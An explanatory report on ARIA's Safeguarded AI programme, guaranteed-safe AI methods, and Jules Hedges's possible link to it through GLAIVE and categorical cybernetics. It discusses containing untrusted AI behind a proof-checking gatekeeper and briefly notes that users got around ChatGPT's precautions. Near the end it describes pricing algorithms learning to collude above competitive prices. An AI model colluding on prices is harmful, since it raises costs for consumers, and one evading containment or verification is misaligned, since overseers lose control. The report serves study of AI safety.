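# Jules Hedges, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and guaranteed-safe AI

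## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what was ARIA's theory track meant to produce?

Jules Hedges is a mathematician and computer scientist in Glasgow who uses category theory to study games, control and learning. Hedges has an indirect link to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed-safe AI, which all aim to produce a checkable, quantitative argument that an AI system meets a safety specification in a stated model of the world.

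The name "guaranteed-safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024), a position paper that starts from the weakness of testing. Developers mostly judge a model by trying it on many inputs and by asking skilled people to break it. These tests can show that a model has failures, but finding none is only weak evidence that there are none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

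### World model, specification, verifier

A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. Without one, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, for instance by showing that a controller never sends a command above some voltage. Most of what people mean by harm happens outside the system, after the command is sent. The model only has to describe the parts of the world that bear on the specification, but it has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where a modeller can estimate the odds (such as tomorrow's cloud cover), and Knightian uncertainty, where no one could defend an estimate (such as what a tired operator will do in an emergency). For Knightian uncertainty, the model can give a set of possible behaviours, and the proof then has to hold for every one of them.

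The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of unacceptable ones. It differs from the reward that a learning system maximises, because a system can satisfy a specification completely and then gain nothing by optimising further. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode risk limits that a society has set for itself, ideally by deliberating together.

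The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification, and produces the guarantee. At its strongest, the guarantee is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. If nobody can find such a proof, it may be a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation or, weaker still, an estimate of that limit that converges on the true value as computing time grows. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system works inside. However, the guarantee applies only to that combination of system, model and specification, so if any of them changes, somebody has to do the verification again.

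ARIA's version gave much of this work to an AI system. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the plan in its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One adapted copy of a leading AI model would help experts write the world model and the specification, which teams of people would then audit. Another copy would search for proofs. A training procedure would turn a third copy into a neural network suited to verification. Each proof would come with a certificate, an argument that a small, separately verified program can check with little computation, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. If verification of the main controller failed, a backup that performed less well but had stronger guarantees would take over.

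### A power-grid controller

Dalrymple had in mind several demonstrations, including balancing electricity grids. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI controller decides from minute to minute how much power each plant and battery feeds into a grid. The world model describes the lines, the plants, the weather and the demand. The specification caps the chance of an overload at 1% a year. The controller comes with a certificate that the chance of an overload is at most 1 in 100,000 per hour.

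That sounds ample, and it falls well short. A year has 8,760 hours, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is no more than the sum of the hourly chances:

8,760 × 0.00001 = 0.0876, or 8.76%.

The sum is valid whether or not bad hours tend to cluster. If the bound also holds in each hour regardless of what happened before, the yearly figure can be tightened to 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^8,760, or about 8.4%, which is only slightly lower. The grid may overload far less often than this, because the bound gives only a maximum probability, but the certificate does not show that the grid meets the yearly limit. That would require an hourly bound of 0.01 ÷ 8,760, or about 1.14 in a million.

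One type of certificate that Dalrymple lists uses a supermartingale, which is in effect a scoring function. It gives every state of the modelled grid a score of zero or more, and any state with an overloaded line a score of at least 1. The proof shows that the expected score never rises during the hour. If the grid starts the hour with a score of 0.00001, its chance of reaching an overload within the hour is therefore at most 0.00001. Finding a suitable function for a large grid is very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier, which is why the programme could consider leaving the search to an untrusted AI.

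Certificates of the kind the programme wanted are conditional on the starting score: if the system satisfies some condition now, then the probability of some later event lies within a stated range. To add up the risk over 8,760 hours, someone must also show that the grid meets the condition again at the start of each hour, or else include the chance that it does not.

The proof covers every situation that the model allows, including ones that no tester would have thought to try. It does not cover what the model gets wrong or leaves out, such as a heatwave that makes real lines sag more than modelled ones, or an attack on the sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at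 least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 100,000 per hour, even a controller that never overloads the modelled grid has a guaranteed probability of only 91.6% of avoiding an overload on the real grid for a year. So the model has to be about as reliable as the controller. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the actual grid rather than from a proof, which is partly why it matters whether people write the model or a machine learns it.

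### Why category theory?

A grid model good enough to certify anything is too much for one team to build. Dalrymple also wanted to connect models from different fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in the grid model, and a vaccine project would change the epidemic. The people who build these models use different kinds of mathematics. Engineers write differential equations, reliability analysts use Markov processes (systems that jump at random between states), and others use Petri nets (diagrams of how a process consumes some things and produces others).

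Category theory is the mathematics of things that can be connected end to end. These components can be pictured as boxes with typed sockets. If the output of one box fits the input of the next, the two together make a new box, and a longer chain gives the same result however its boxes are grouped. The theory's rules govern the connections and leave open what the boxes contain, so the same rules can apply to a circuit, a computer program and a random process. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes the programme's choice of category theory as a bet. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, Ammann points out that graphs, Petri nets and electronic circuits are all diagrams in this sense, so one common framework could hold them all. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025), who watched the programme from outside, guessed that another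 motive was that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

Everyone wanted a compositional method, meaning one that can compute the analysis of a whole from the analyses of its parts. With such a method, when the team responsible for the wind farms revises its model, the other teams can keep their own results and recompute only the connections. It is hard to see how else one could verify a model that hundreds of people maintain over many years.

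A system built from safe parts is not necessarily safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for a formal model of AI agents and their capabilities, in which two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal alone can reach it together, because between them they have everything needed for a step that neither could take alone. Similarly, two batteries on the grid might each have a controller that is safe for its own line, but both could start charging when the price drops and overload the line they share. This does not rule out compositional methods, but the analysis of each part must record more than whether the part is safe. It must also record what the part draws from the rest of the system and what its neighbours must do for its guarantee to hold. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and two of the programme's theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published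 work on it in April 2026.

### The task of the 22 theory projects

The original programme had three technical areas: tools (TA1), machine learning (TA2) and applications (TA3). The theory track, TA1.1, came first because the rest depended on it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the track lists 22 projects led by Creators, ARIA's term for everyone it funds. Their joint task was to define the syntax and formal semantics of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates.

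Syntax here means the rules for building expressions from smaller ones, and a way of storing them so that several people can edit them and merge their versions, as programmers do with code. Semantics fixes which mathematical object each expression stands for. Without it, a proof about a file called "grid model" would have no definite subject. Dalrymple wanted the languages to provide what the thesis calls a "meta-ontology", a framework in which others can write their own descriptions, instead of a list of the kinds of things in the world. Dalrymple thought such lists had been the mistake of early AI research. Differential equations are one such framework, since physicists use them to describe both planets and pendulums although neither is built in.

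The projects approached this in many ways. Sam Staton's group at Oxford worked on imprecise probability, which uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Fernando Rosas at Sussex studied how much detail can be left out of a world model while keeping its simulations accurate. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey set out to build a logic linking specifications of machine-learning components to specifications of the physical systems around them, and Mirco Giacobbe in Birmingham worked on supermartingale certificates. David Corfield, a philosopher, also took part, and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), a non-profit company, had a programming-language project.

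ARIA describes the intended output as a single artefact, a dissertation-length definition of the languages, free for anyone to use. A single text makes sense because a specification in one team's logic is useless for a world model in another team's calculus unless somebody has worked out how the two fit together. Dalrymple therefore planned to judge the teams largely by how much they built on one another's work, and allowed them to switch problems quarterly or even monthly where that made sense. In a comment under Baez's post, Capucci acknowledged that much of the work consisted of putting existing things together, and that the novelty was mostly in doing it all at once.

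The main candidate for unifying the pieces was the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) bring systems with open connections, the ways of wiring them together, and the maps from one system to another into one framework. Such a map might relate a detailed model of a substation to a simplified one. Their worked cases include Petri nets and Moore machines, devices whose output depends only on their current state. In *Category-theoretic systems theory*, a February 2025 talk, Corfield already put DOTS at the centre of the programme's approach.

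### The pivot and the programme in late 2026

In November 2025, shortly before final applications were due, ARIA cancelled its selection of a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper. It had planned to give the winner £18 million and had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It put the £18 million into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy would probably soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple also thought it was already more likely than not that no team would win.

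The theory track narrowed at about the same time. Baez, who was in Edinburgh during the programme's week-long meeting there, reported on 20 November in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that all but a few teams "have been cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted. Myers would no longer have to integrate all the formalisms. Three parts remained: a "categorical core" of software for programming with category-theoretic concepts, DOTS, and some example applications. Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" covering all of this by September 2026.

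Baez was relaying conversations and apologised in advance for errors, so this is good evidence of the direction but weaker evidence on the details. By May 2026, Dalrymple had become Technical Advisor and Ammann had become director. When announcing that change, however, ARIA said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the TA1 Creators' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. The two accounts can both be true, because a team can keep its grant and stated objectives even if the people writing the central document stop waiting for its results.

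The second thesis, of May 2026, gives a reason for the new course besides the speed of AI progress. The original plan had counted on international agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind gatekeepers. Ammann thinks such an agreement is now less likely to come in time, so he turns the programme towards making society more resilient. AI agents now write software faster than anyone can check it, and the programme is to supply tools that let large numbers of them produce software, hardware designs and control systems with proofs. Applications start with cybersecurity, and ARIA dropped its planned second funding round for physical systems such as power grids. The theory work still aims to produce a reference definition of the languages, now with a library of results about composition. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the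 foundation of modern databases.

The three-part structure survives this, but what is being verified has changed. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple described treating unsafe AI "kind of like uranium". The AI stays in a containment vessel and produces an artefact together with a proof, and only the artefact is released. The proof then has to cover a piece of software, perhaps with small neural networks in it, and the large AI that wrote it needs no certificate. For a firewall, most of the world model shrinks to a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do, which is far easier to write down than a model of a national grid with people in it.

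By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven, including GLAIVE's, as closed. The closed projects may have reached the end of their grants rather than been cut short by ARIA. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still described the dissertation-length definition as an intended output, and it does not seem to have been published by early December. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

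New funding is going to teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then attacks the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* notice put the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building the software. Proposals for the autumn round closed on 31 October 2026, and applicants were to hear by the end of November. On 3 December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was still inviting applications, with the dates of the next round to follow.

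## Was Jules Hedges an ARIA grantee, and what did the project linked to them do?

Jules Hedges does not appear in ARIA's published lists of its theory Creators. In the fuller list, which includes team members as well as leads, Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs lead the project at GLAIVE, and André Videla and Dylan Braithwaite are their team. The evidence for a link comes from John Baez, who counted Hedges among the people working for GLAIVE in February 2025. Hedges may well have done work that ARIA paid for, but nothing known shows that ARIA made Hedges a grantee.

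Baez's evidence is second-hand but stronger than it looks. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, wrote that ARIA supported GLAIVE and gave six names for the company: the four on ARIA's list, plus Hedges and another category theorist, Neil Ghani. He introduced his account of its work with "I hear", and in a draft posted earlier that day on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server, he said he did not know enough about what GLAIVE was doing. But the draft already had all six names before David Corfield pointed him to ARIA's list of Creators, so he did not get Hedges's name by misreading that list. He then copied ARIA's entry for GLAIVE, with its four names, into the finished post and left his own six further down. Both lists can be right, since a company can have people who do not work on a particular grant.

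### Other places to look

The best reason to doubt that Hedges worked on the grant is an undated set of biographies on Renaissance Philanthropy's page for a separate project, *A Structured Representation of Tactics for Machine-Assisted Theorem Proving*. That project uses machine learning to create tactics, the small programs that carry out steps of a proof in software such as Lean. Hedges, Mihejevs, Videla and Braithwaite are four of its five members. Mihejevs's biography calls her the principal investigator of the ARIA project at GLAIVE, Videla's mentions GLAIVE, and Braithwaite's mentions both GLAIVE and the ARIA grant. Hedges's mentions neither, but it is only two sentences long, and Hedges could have worked for the company without working on this grant, or left before the page was written.

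A message from December 2025 is weak evidence to the contrary. A member of the Zulip server wrote that Master, Hedges and Mihejevs seemed to have left the Mathematically Structured Programming group at the University of Strathclyde "essentially, to work on AI", although Hedges was still supervising a student. Soon afterwards, in the same thread (Hedges and Choudhury, 2025), Hedges described the group's interests without addressing the remark, and Vikraman Choudhury, who had recently joined the group, wrote that the people who had left were still its friends. Two of the three ran GLAIVE's ARIA project, so "AI" could mean GLAIVE, but the member did not say where any of them went.

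The University of Strathclyde's undated *Dr Jules Hedges* page lists Hedges as a Chancellor's Fellow and shows four projects, none of them from ARIA. This doesn't rule out an ARIA grant, because the page shows only some of Hedges's projects and a grant to GLAIVE would go to the company rather than the university.

The company register could show whether Hedges has been a director of GLAIVE, which is a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that non-profits often use. Company Record's *GLASGOW LAB FOR AI VERIFICATION LTD*, on a site that republishes register data, says GLAIVE was incorporated on 29 July 2024 and has no accounts for it. CorpSignals' *Glasgow Lab For Ai Verification Ltd*, on another such site, counts three directors without naming them. Its summary of recent filings mentions Videla as a director and records that Master's directorship ended on 18 May 2026.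 Hedges could be one of the three, but this is not evidence that they are. Even a full list of directors would not show who did the research, because companies do not have to register their staff.

Funding acknowledgements are a more direct test, because authors write them to credit particular grants. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) credits ARIA with supporting one of its authors, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who leads a theory project. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) names its Safeguarded AI grant, "Qbs4Safety". A similar acknowledgement in a paper by Hedges would nearly settle the question, but none has come to light. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024), which Hedges wrote with Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto, can't settle it, because it came out three months before GLAIVE existed. A lack of acknowledgements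 wouldn't prove much either, because people hired to build a programming language may publish few papers while they do it.

### GLAIVE's project and type theory

GLAIVE's project was called "True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total". The team wanted to develop a type theory in which people could write the constructions of category theory directly as code. They then planned to use it to develop theorems that the rest of Safeguarded AI needed.

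A type theory is a set of rules that gives every expression in a language a type, such as "number" or "function from words to numbers", and determines which expressions can be combined. A compiler that checks types will reject a program that takes the square root of a word. In richer type theories, a type can also include a property, such as "list in ascending order", and a program has that type only if it comes with a proof that the property holds, so checking the types also checks the proof.

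Types and categories are closely related. *Logical Relations on Display* (2026) shows how for a small language, where each way of forming a type matches a universal property, a description of something by how it connects to everything else. For pairs, this means that if a sensor's output determines both a voltage and a current, exactly one function from that output to (voltage, current) pairs agrees with both. Anyone using pairs needs to know only this, not how the computer stores them. The paper also notes that someone who proves results for a simple language in this style can later add features such as recursion and keep the existing work.

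Universal properties are on ARIA's list of structures that existing languages do not support and that GLAIVE wanted to encode. The simplest item on the list is the functor, a translation from one category to another. It sends each object to an object and each arrow to an arrow, and it has to obey two laws:

F(id) = id

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

The first law is that doing nothing translates to doing nothing. The second is that translating two steps and then joining them gives the same result as joining them first and then translating.

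Programmers use functors all the time, usually without the laws being checked. The standard example is the operation "map", which applies a function to every entry in a list. A faulty version that also reverses the list still takes a function and a list and returns a list of the right type, so the compiler of an ordinary typed language such as Haskell accepts it. Given the list 3, 5, 8 and the function that leaves every number alone, it returns 8, 5, 3, which breaks the first law. If the program doubles the numbers in one pass and adds one in a second pass, the two reversals cancel and the result is 7, 11, 17. If it does both in a single pass, the result is 17, 11, 7, which breaks the second law. Compilers and programmers often merge two passes to save time, and with this version of map the merge would change the answer without warning.

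The same mistake in a world model would be worse, because a proof might depend on it. Suppose two power lines run end to end, each losing 0.4 megawatts, and a simplified model rounds every loss to the nearest megawatt. One team simplifies each line and then joins them, getting a total loss of 0 + 0 = 0. Another team joins the lines first, getting a loss of 0.8, which rounds to 1. Rounding therefore breaks the second law, and anything the first team proves is about a grid that loses no power.

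Rounding up breaks the law too, since the separate lines now give 1 + 1 = 2 and the joined line gives 1. But this error is always on the safe side, because the sum of the parts never understates the loss of the whole. Mathematicians call a law that holds in only one direction "lax". ARIA wanted its theorists to "soundly overapproximate" real applications, which means erring on the safe side in this way. So a useful language has to distinguish exact translations from those that are only safe, and reject those that are neither.

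GLAIVE's list also included more elaborate structures:

- A Kan extension takes a translation that is defined on part of a category and extends it to the rest in the best available way.
- Lax limits and colimits combine many pieces into one when the pieces fit together only in a lax sense.
- A Grothendieck construction takes a family of categories and assembles them into a single one. The family might have one category of systems for every possible interface.

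Anyone who builds a large model from other people's models will do all of these things in some form, whether or not they use the names.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Agda can already enforce the functor laws. A library can require a proof of both laws with every functor, and the software will then reject the faulty map. But people have to write and maintain those proofs, and more elaborate structures need many more of them. Braithwaite's biography describes the aim as a language that represents mathematical structures "more ergonomically", which suggests that GLAIVE was meant to build the laws into the language so that users would not have to keep proving them. This would make it much easier for many teams to connect their models without breaking something.

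### What came of it

According to the same biographies, the team was working on an implementation. But no compiler, paper or website from the project has been found, and ARIA lists it as "Closed" without giving outputs or a reason. The nearest published work is Videla's *Container Morphisms for Composable Interactive Systems* (2024), which uses two demonstrations to show how to build interactive programs from smaller parts. Its basic component, the container, describes what a program can request and which responses are possible for each request. Videla suggests a type theory for bidirectional systems as one direction for future work. The paper dates from July 2024, the month GLAIVE was incorporated, so it is better evidence of Videla's interests than of what ARIA's funding produced.

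Software for programming with category theory remained part of the programme after ARIA narrowed the theory track. According to Azimuth in November 2025, Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two unnamed people were to build this "categorical core", the part closest to GLAIVE's project. Master was to build one of the example applications, on coloured Petri nets, whose tokens can be of different kinds. The programme has since produced at least one experimental language, alifib, which a notebook hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch presents. Alifib is also a proof assistant, runs in a web browser and uses diagrams as programs. It comes from a different project from GLAIVE.

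### Hedges's own work and the people in the programme

Hedges held the lectureship at Strathclyde and research posts in Oxford and at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. Renaissance Philanthropy describes Hedges's main interest as the theory of bidirectional processes and its use in economics, machine learning and software, which Hedges calls categorical cybernetics.

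A bidirectional process sends one thing forwards and another back. Suppose a battery is empty, charging it for an hour costs £2, and a full battery will be worth £10 at the end of that hour. Going forwards, the process takes the state "empty" to the state "full". Going backwards, it takes the later value of £10 to a present value of £8. If a second hour is added after the first, the states run forwards through both hours, and the values run back through the second and then the first. Value iteration, a standard method for finding the best decisions, repeats this backward step while comparing the available actions. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto published a paper on this in 2023, *Value iteration is optic composition*. "Optic" is a mathematical name for such a two-way process.

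Hedges has also written a series of posts on developing a bidirectional programming language, which is close to GLAIVE's work. An ordinary program can use a value twice or ignore it. In a bidirectional program, each use of a value sends data back, so if a value is used twice, the language needs a rule for merging what comes back. When a neural network is being trained, that data consists of gradients, which can be added. Other kinds of data may have no sensible merging rule, and the type checker then has to forbid the second use. Hedges has pursued related work through the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, whose projects include a study of whether pricing algorithms learn to collude.

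Several people who had written papers with Hedges later joined ARIA's theory track. Matteo Capucci and Eigil Rischel co-wrote *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (2021) with him. Capucci then led a project on specification languages, and Rischel joined one that Paweł Sobociński led in Tallinn. Sobociński and Elena Di Lavore, who joined Sam Staton's team at Oxford, had written a 2021 paper with Hedges on games played over networks. Braithwaite, of GLAIVE, wrote a 2023 paper with Hedges and Toby St Clere Smithe on Bayesian inference. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Dylan Braithwaite* page, Hedges was also the principal investigator for Braithwaite's doctoral studentship, which ran from 2021 to 2026.

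With so many former co-authors in the programme, some of Hedges's ideas very probably reached it, though this is an inference, since none of these people seems to have said so in print. The evidence is firmer for Baez, who had decided not to take part in the programme. He has written that his work on cospans, a way of describing systems with open connections, was an inspiration for the double operadic theory of systems.

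## What does Hedges think mathematics can guarantee about AI systems?

Hedges's boldest claim is that a neural network's design could determine which outcomes it acts to bring about, whatever it later learns. The claim appears in *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a blog post that the CyberCat Institute published on 18 March 2024, four months before GLAIVE existed. Hedges co-founded the institute, whose full name is the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics. The body of the post doesn't name its author, but the writer uses "I" throughout and wants to extend categorical cybernetics. Hedges coined that term in 2019, according to Capucci's *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023), so the author is probably Hedges.

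Hedges counts any AI system that affects the world as an agent, including a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent has preferences if it selects actions to bring about some states of the world and avoid others, even if it doesn't intend anything. A thermostat, for example, has a preference that somebody else chose for it. Hedges wants to design networks for which one can prove in advance that the learned system will act on its designer's preferences.

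Most safety methods start after the design stage, when people try to interpret a trained network, supervise it, or constrain what it does in use. Hedges would keep these methods and add invariant preferences as the first of several layers of defence. A proof about the design would cover every network with that design, whereas ARIA's certificates lapse when somebody retrains the controller. This would be very useful for a system that keeps learning after release.

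The post was a pitch for research that the institute had no money to do, and there is little sign that the work ever began. In November 2025, it was the latest of three posts in the CyberCat Institute's *Archive of category 'AI safety'*. The short literature review in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) cites four works by Hedges and co-authors, including a 2022 book, *The Road to General Intelligence*, but none is about invariant preferences.

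### How a design can guarantee anything

Some guarantees of this type already exist. Suppose a network g gives each photograph a score for how likely it is to contain a bird, and the score should not change when someone flips the photograph left to right. A designer can build a second network f out of g:

f(x) = g(x) + g(mirror(x))

Flipping a photograph twice restores it, so f(mirror(x)) = g(mirror(x)) + g(x) = f(x). The proof does not depend on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it holds even for the random weights the network starts with. A developer could instead train g on flipped photographs and hope that it learns to give a photograph and its mirror image the same output. That often works well, but it doesn't guarantee that the outputs will match for a new photograph.

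Geometric deep learning applies this idea to whole families of symmetries, such as shifts and rotations. The usual requirement is

f(s · x) = s · f(x)

for every symmetry s, which means that transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming its output. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, do this for shifts. If a bird moves ten pixels to the right, so does the network's response to it.

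Symmetries are of little help with some kinds of data, such as the source code of a program. *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces them with something more general called an algebra, which is a rule for combining things into one thing of the same kind. One such rule applies a symmetry to a picture and returns a picture. Another takes the vectors (lists of numbers) for two expressions and returns a vector for their sum.

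A network with this second structure processes (2 + 3) + 4 by applying one learned unit to 2 and 3, and then to the result and 4. If it gives 2 + 3 and 5 the same vector, it must also give (2 + 3) + 4 and 5 + 4 the same vector, whatever its weights. Hedges was excited that one could build the grammar of a programming language into a network almost mechanically this way. The paper treats a network as a map with an extra input for its weights. Hedges already worked with such maps, which are one of the two building blocks of categorical cybernetics.

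A coalgebra works in the opposite direction, unfolding one thing. For a thermostat, it takes the current state and gives a command to the heater, along with the next state for each temperature the sensor might report. Repeating this step generates the thermostat's behaviour for any sequence of temperatures. Hedges suspects that preferences are coalgebraic because they describe a network's outputs, whereas geometric symmetries describe its inputs.

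This is plausible, since a preference about the state of the world usually concerns a course of action rather than one answer. But Hedges offers it only as a hint, without a definition or a theorem. Inputs and outputs are also less separate than Hedges suggests, because the symmetry in the equation above acts on both. And a coalgebra can describe any behaviour. A miswired thermostat that heats the room whenever it is already too hot has a coalgebra of the same type as a working one. A theory of invariant preferences would need a further condition that distinguishes the two and holds for every setting of the weights.

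Andrew Dudzik, who co-wrote the original paper, has also been cautious. In the slides *Tensor Species* (Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues, 2025), he said that a small group at Google DeepMind believed abstract mathematics could inform the design of new networks, "even though history suggests otherwise". He warned that theory made for ordinary programs can mislead when people apply it to neural ones. Some of the paper's other authors worked at Symbolica, a start-up that raised $30 million on the strength of the approach. By February 2025, according to Baez, its founder had fallen out with the category theorists and fired some of them. The dispute was about the company's direction, so it is weak evidence about the mathematics, but it broke up one of the groups most likely to develop that mathematics.

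### Preference and loss

Hedges thought the project would have to begin with a deep study of how preference relates to loss. The preference that actions optimise can differ from the loss that training optimises, which is a number such as the average error on a set of examples. A chess program trained to imitate club players reaches its lowest loss when it blunders as often as they do, although each blunder makes it less likely to satisfy a preference for winning.

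One known connection, which Hedges mentions, is the softmax rule. It turns scores into probabilities. If action a has utility u(a), the rule selects it with probability

p(a) = e^(u(a)/T) / Σ e^(u(b)/T)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. T is called the temperature, because physicists use the same formula, under the name of the Boltzmann distribution, for the chance of finding a system in a state with a given energy.

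Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with utilities 2 and 0. At temperature 1, it takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. At temperature 0.5, this falls to 1.8%. The probability keeps falling as the temperature drops but never reaches zero. Over 100 independent decisions at temperature 0.5, the agent has an 84% chance of taking the worse action at least once.

The worse action keeps some probability because softmax probabilities maximise expected utility plus the temperature T times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are. At temperature 1, always taking the better action gives a utility of 2 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 2. The softmax mixture gives about 1.76 and 0.37, for a total of about 2.13.

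The same formula appears in training. When a network has to choose the right answer, its loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to that answer. At temperature 1, the loss is 0.127 if the right answer leads by 2 points and 0.018 if it leads by 4. No finite lead brings the loss to zero, and training makes the wrong answer rarer without ruling it out.

At temperature 0.1, the worse action in the example has about a two-in-a-billion chance of being chosen, which might be small enough to satisfy everyone. The bigger problem for Hedges is that training sets the scores. If further training swaps the 2 and the 0, the agent will favour the other action just as strongly. Whatever the weights, a softmax guarantees only that every action has some chance of being chosen, which is close to the opposite of what Hedges wants.

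### Forbidding actions and forbidding states

A designer can rule out an action with a mask. Just before the softmax, the program replaces the action's score with minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. This holds for every setting of the weights, so it is the kind of guarantee Hedges has in mind. Game-playing programs use masks to exclude illegal moves.

Hedges's preferences, however, are about states of the world, which are much harder to exclude. For example, a battery might share a power line that can carry 10 megawatts with its neighbours. When the neighbours draw 7, the battery can safely charge at 2, but when they draw 9, charging at 2 overloads the line. A permanent ban on charging would make the battery useless and would not prevent overloads, because the neighbours can cause one by themselves. The mask therefore has to depend on the situation, so someone has to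 predict what each action will lead to. The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model used to make that prediction.

Looking one step ahead is not enough either. Suppose the battery must hold 4 megawatt-hours by 6 p.m. to protect a hospital overnight, and it can gain 2 an hour. If it holds 1 at 5 p.m., no available action can prevent failure. The controller's mistake was leaving the battery idle at 4 p.m., although that broke no rule at the time. A sound mask has to keep the system inside a set of states from which it can always stay safe. Each state in the set must be acceptable and must allow at least one action whose possible results are all in the set. For a small machine, a computer can find this set by starting with all acceptable states and repeatedly deleting those with no such action. A national grid has far too many states to list. In January 2024, the CyberCat Institute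 published a post about a related problem, how to ensure that a state machine never leaves a safe subset of its states.

The gap between actions and states is even wider for a chatbot. Its actions are words, and a mask can easily stop it from producing a particular word. But banning words does little to prevent a state in which a reader has learned how to make a poison, because other words can carry the same information.

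One existing type of design comes fairly close to the proposal. The designer writes the preference by hand as a formula that scores outcomes, a network learns only to predict outcomes, and a fixed program takes the action whose predicted outcome scores best. The program will act on the same formula whatever the network learns. But the formula has to work on the network's predictions. If the network also learns its own way of encoding the world, the designer does not know in advance which vectors will represent "the line is overloaded", and further training may change them. Hedges describes the proposal as a bridge between good and bad states of the world, which other people have thought about at length, and the low-level design of networks. This type of design does not provide that connection when the encoding is learned.

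### Markets where one model makes many decisions

Three months earlier, CyberCat Institute had published a more modest proposal, *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (11 December 2023), in which mathematics mainly helps people to gather evidence. The text uses "we" throughout and names no author, so its views are best credited to the institute. The proposal covers AI systems that set prices, trade and manage supply chains. The institute mainly worries that decisions which look independent may be connected, because many firms buy software from the same supplier or send their questions to the same large model.

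Suppose ten firms each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging demand next month. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten rely on the same model and it errs in the same way for each of them, the chance is 5%. The average number of mistaken firms is the same in both cases, but a supply chain can cope with one mistaken firm much more easily than with ten.

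Shared models also undermine game theory's assumption that each player can change its choice alone. Suppose two airlines can each charge £100 or £120 for a seat. If both charge £100, each earns £50,000 a week, and if both charge £120, each earns £60,000. If only one charges £100, it earns £75,000 and the other earns £30,000. Each airline earns more at the lower price whatever its rival does, so both charge £100. This is the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither can gain by changing its own price alone. But if one model sets both prices and gives both airlines the same answer, neither price can change alone. The choice is then in effect between £50,000 each and £60,000 each, so passengers pay £120 even though the airlines never agreed to charge it.

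Separate algorithms may get there too. Many pricing programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much profit each action is likely to bring in the long run and corrects the table after every attempt. A program that remembers its rival's last price can learn that a price cut now brings a price war later. If a cut would end high prices for good, and the program values next week's profit at γ times this week's, then staying at £120 pays whenever

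60/(1 − γ) ≥ 75 + 50γ/(1 − γ)

which works out as γ ≥ 0.6. The institute cites a well-known paper of 2020 in which even very simple Q-learning programs settled on prices above the Nash equilibrium. It also disputes how general the result is. In its own research, the outcome depended sensitively on the method of training, and the effect vanished when the programs trained independently in simulated markets.

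The post gives no figures for this, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. It makes sense, because programs that have never interacted could not have learned each other's threats. It also fits the institute's larger argument. If collusion depends on how the programs trained, a supplier that trains all its customers' programs together could matter more than the type of algorithm. The institute thought large language models would probably make things worse, but wrote that virtually nothing was yet known about how they make economic decisions.

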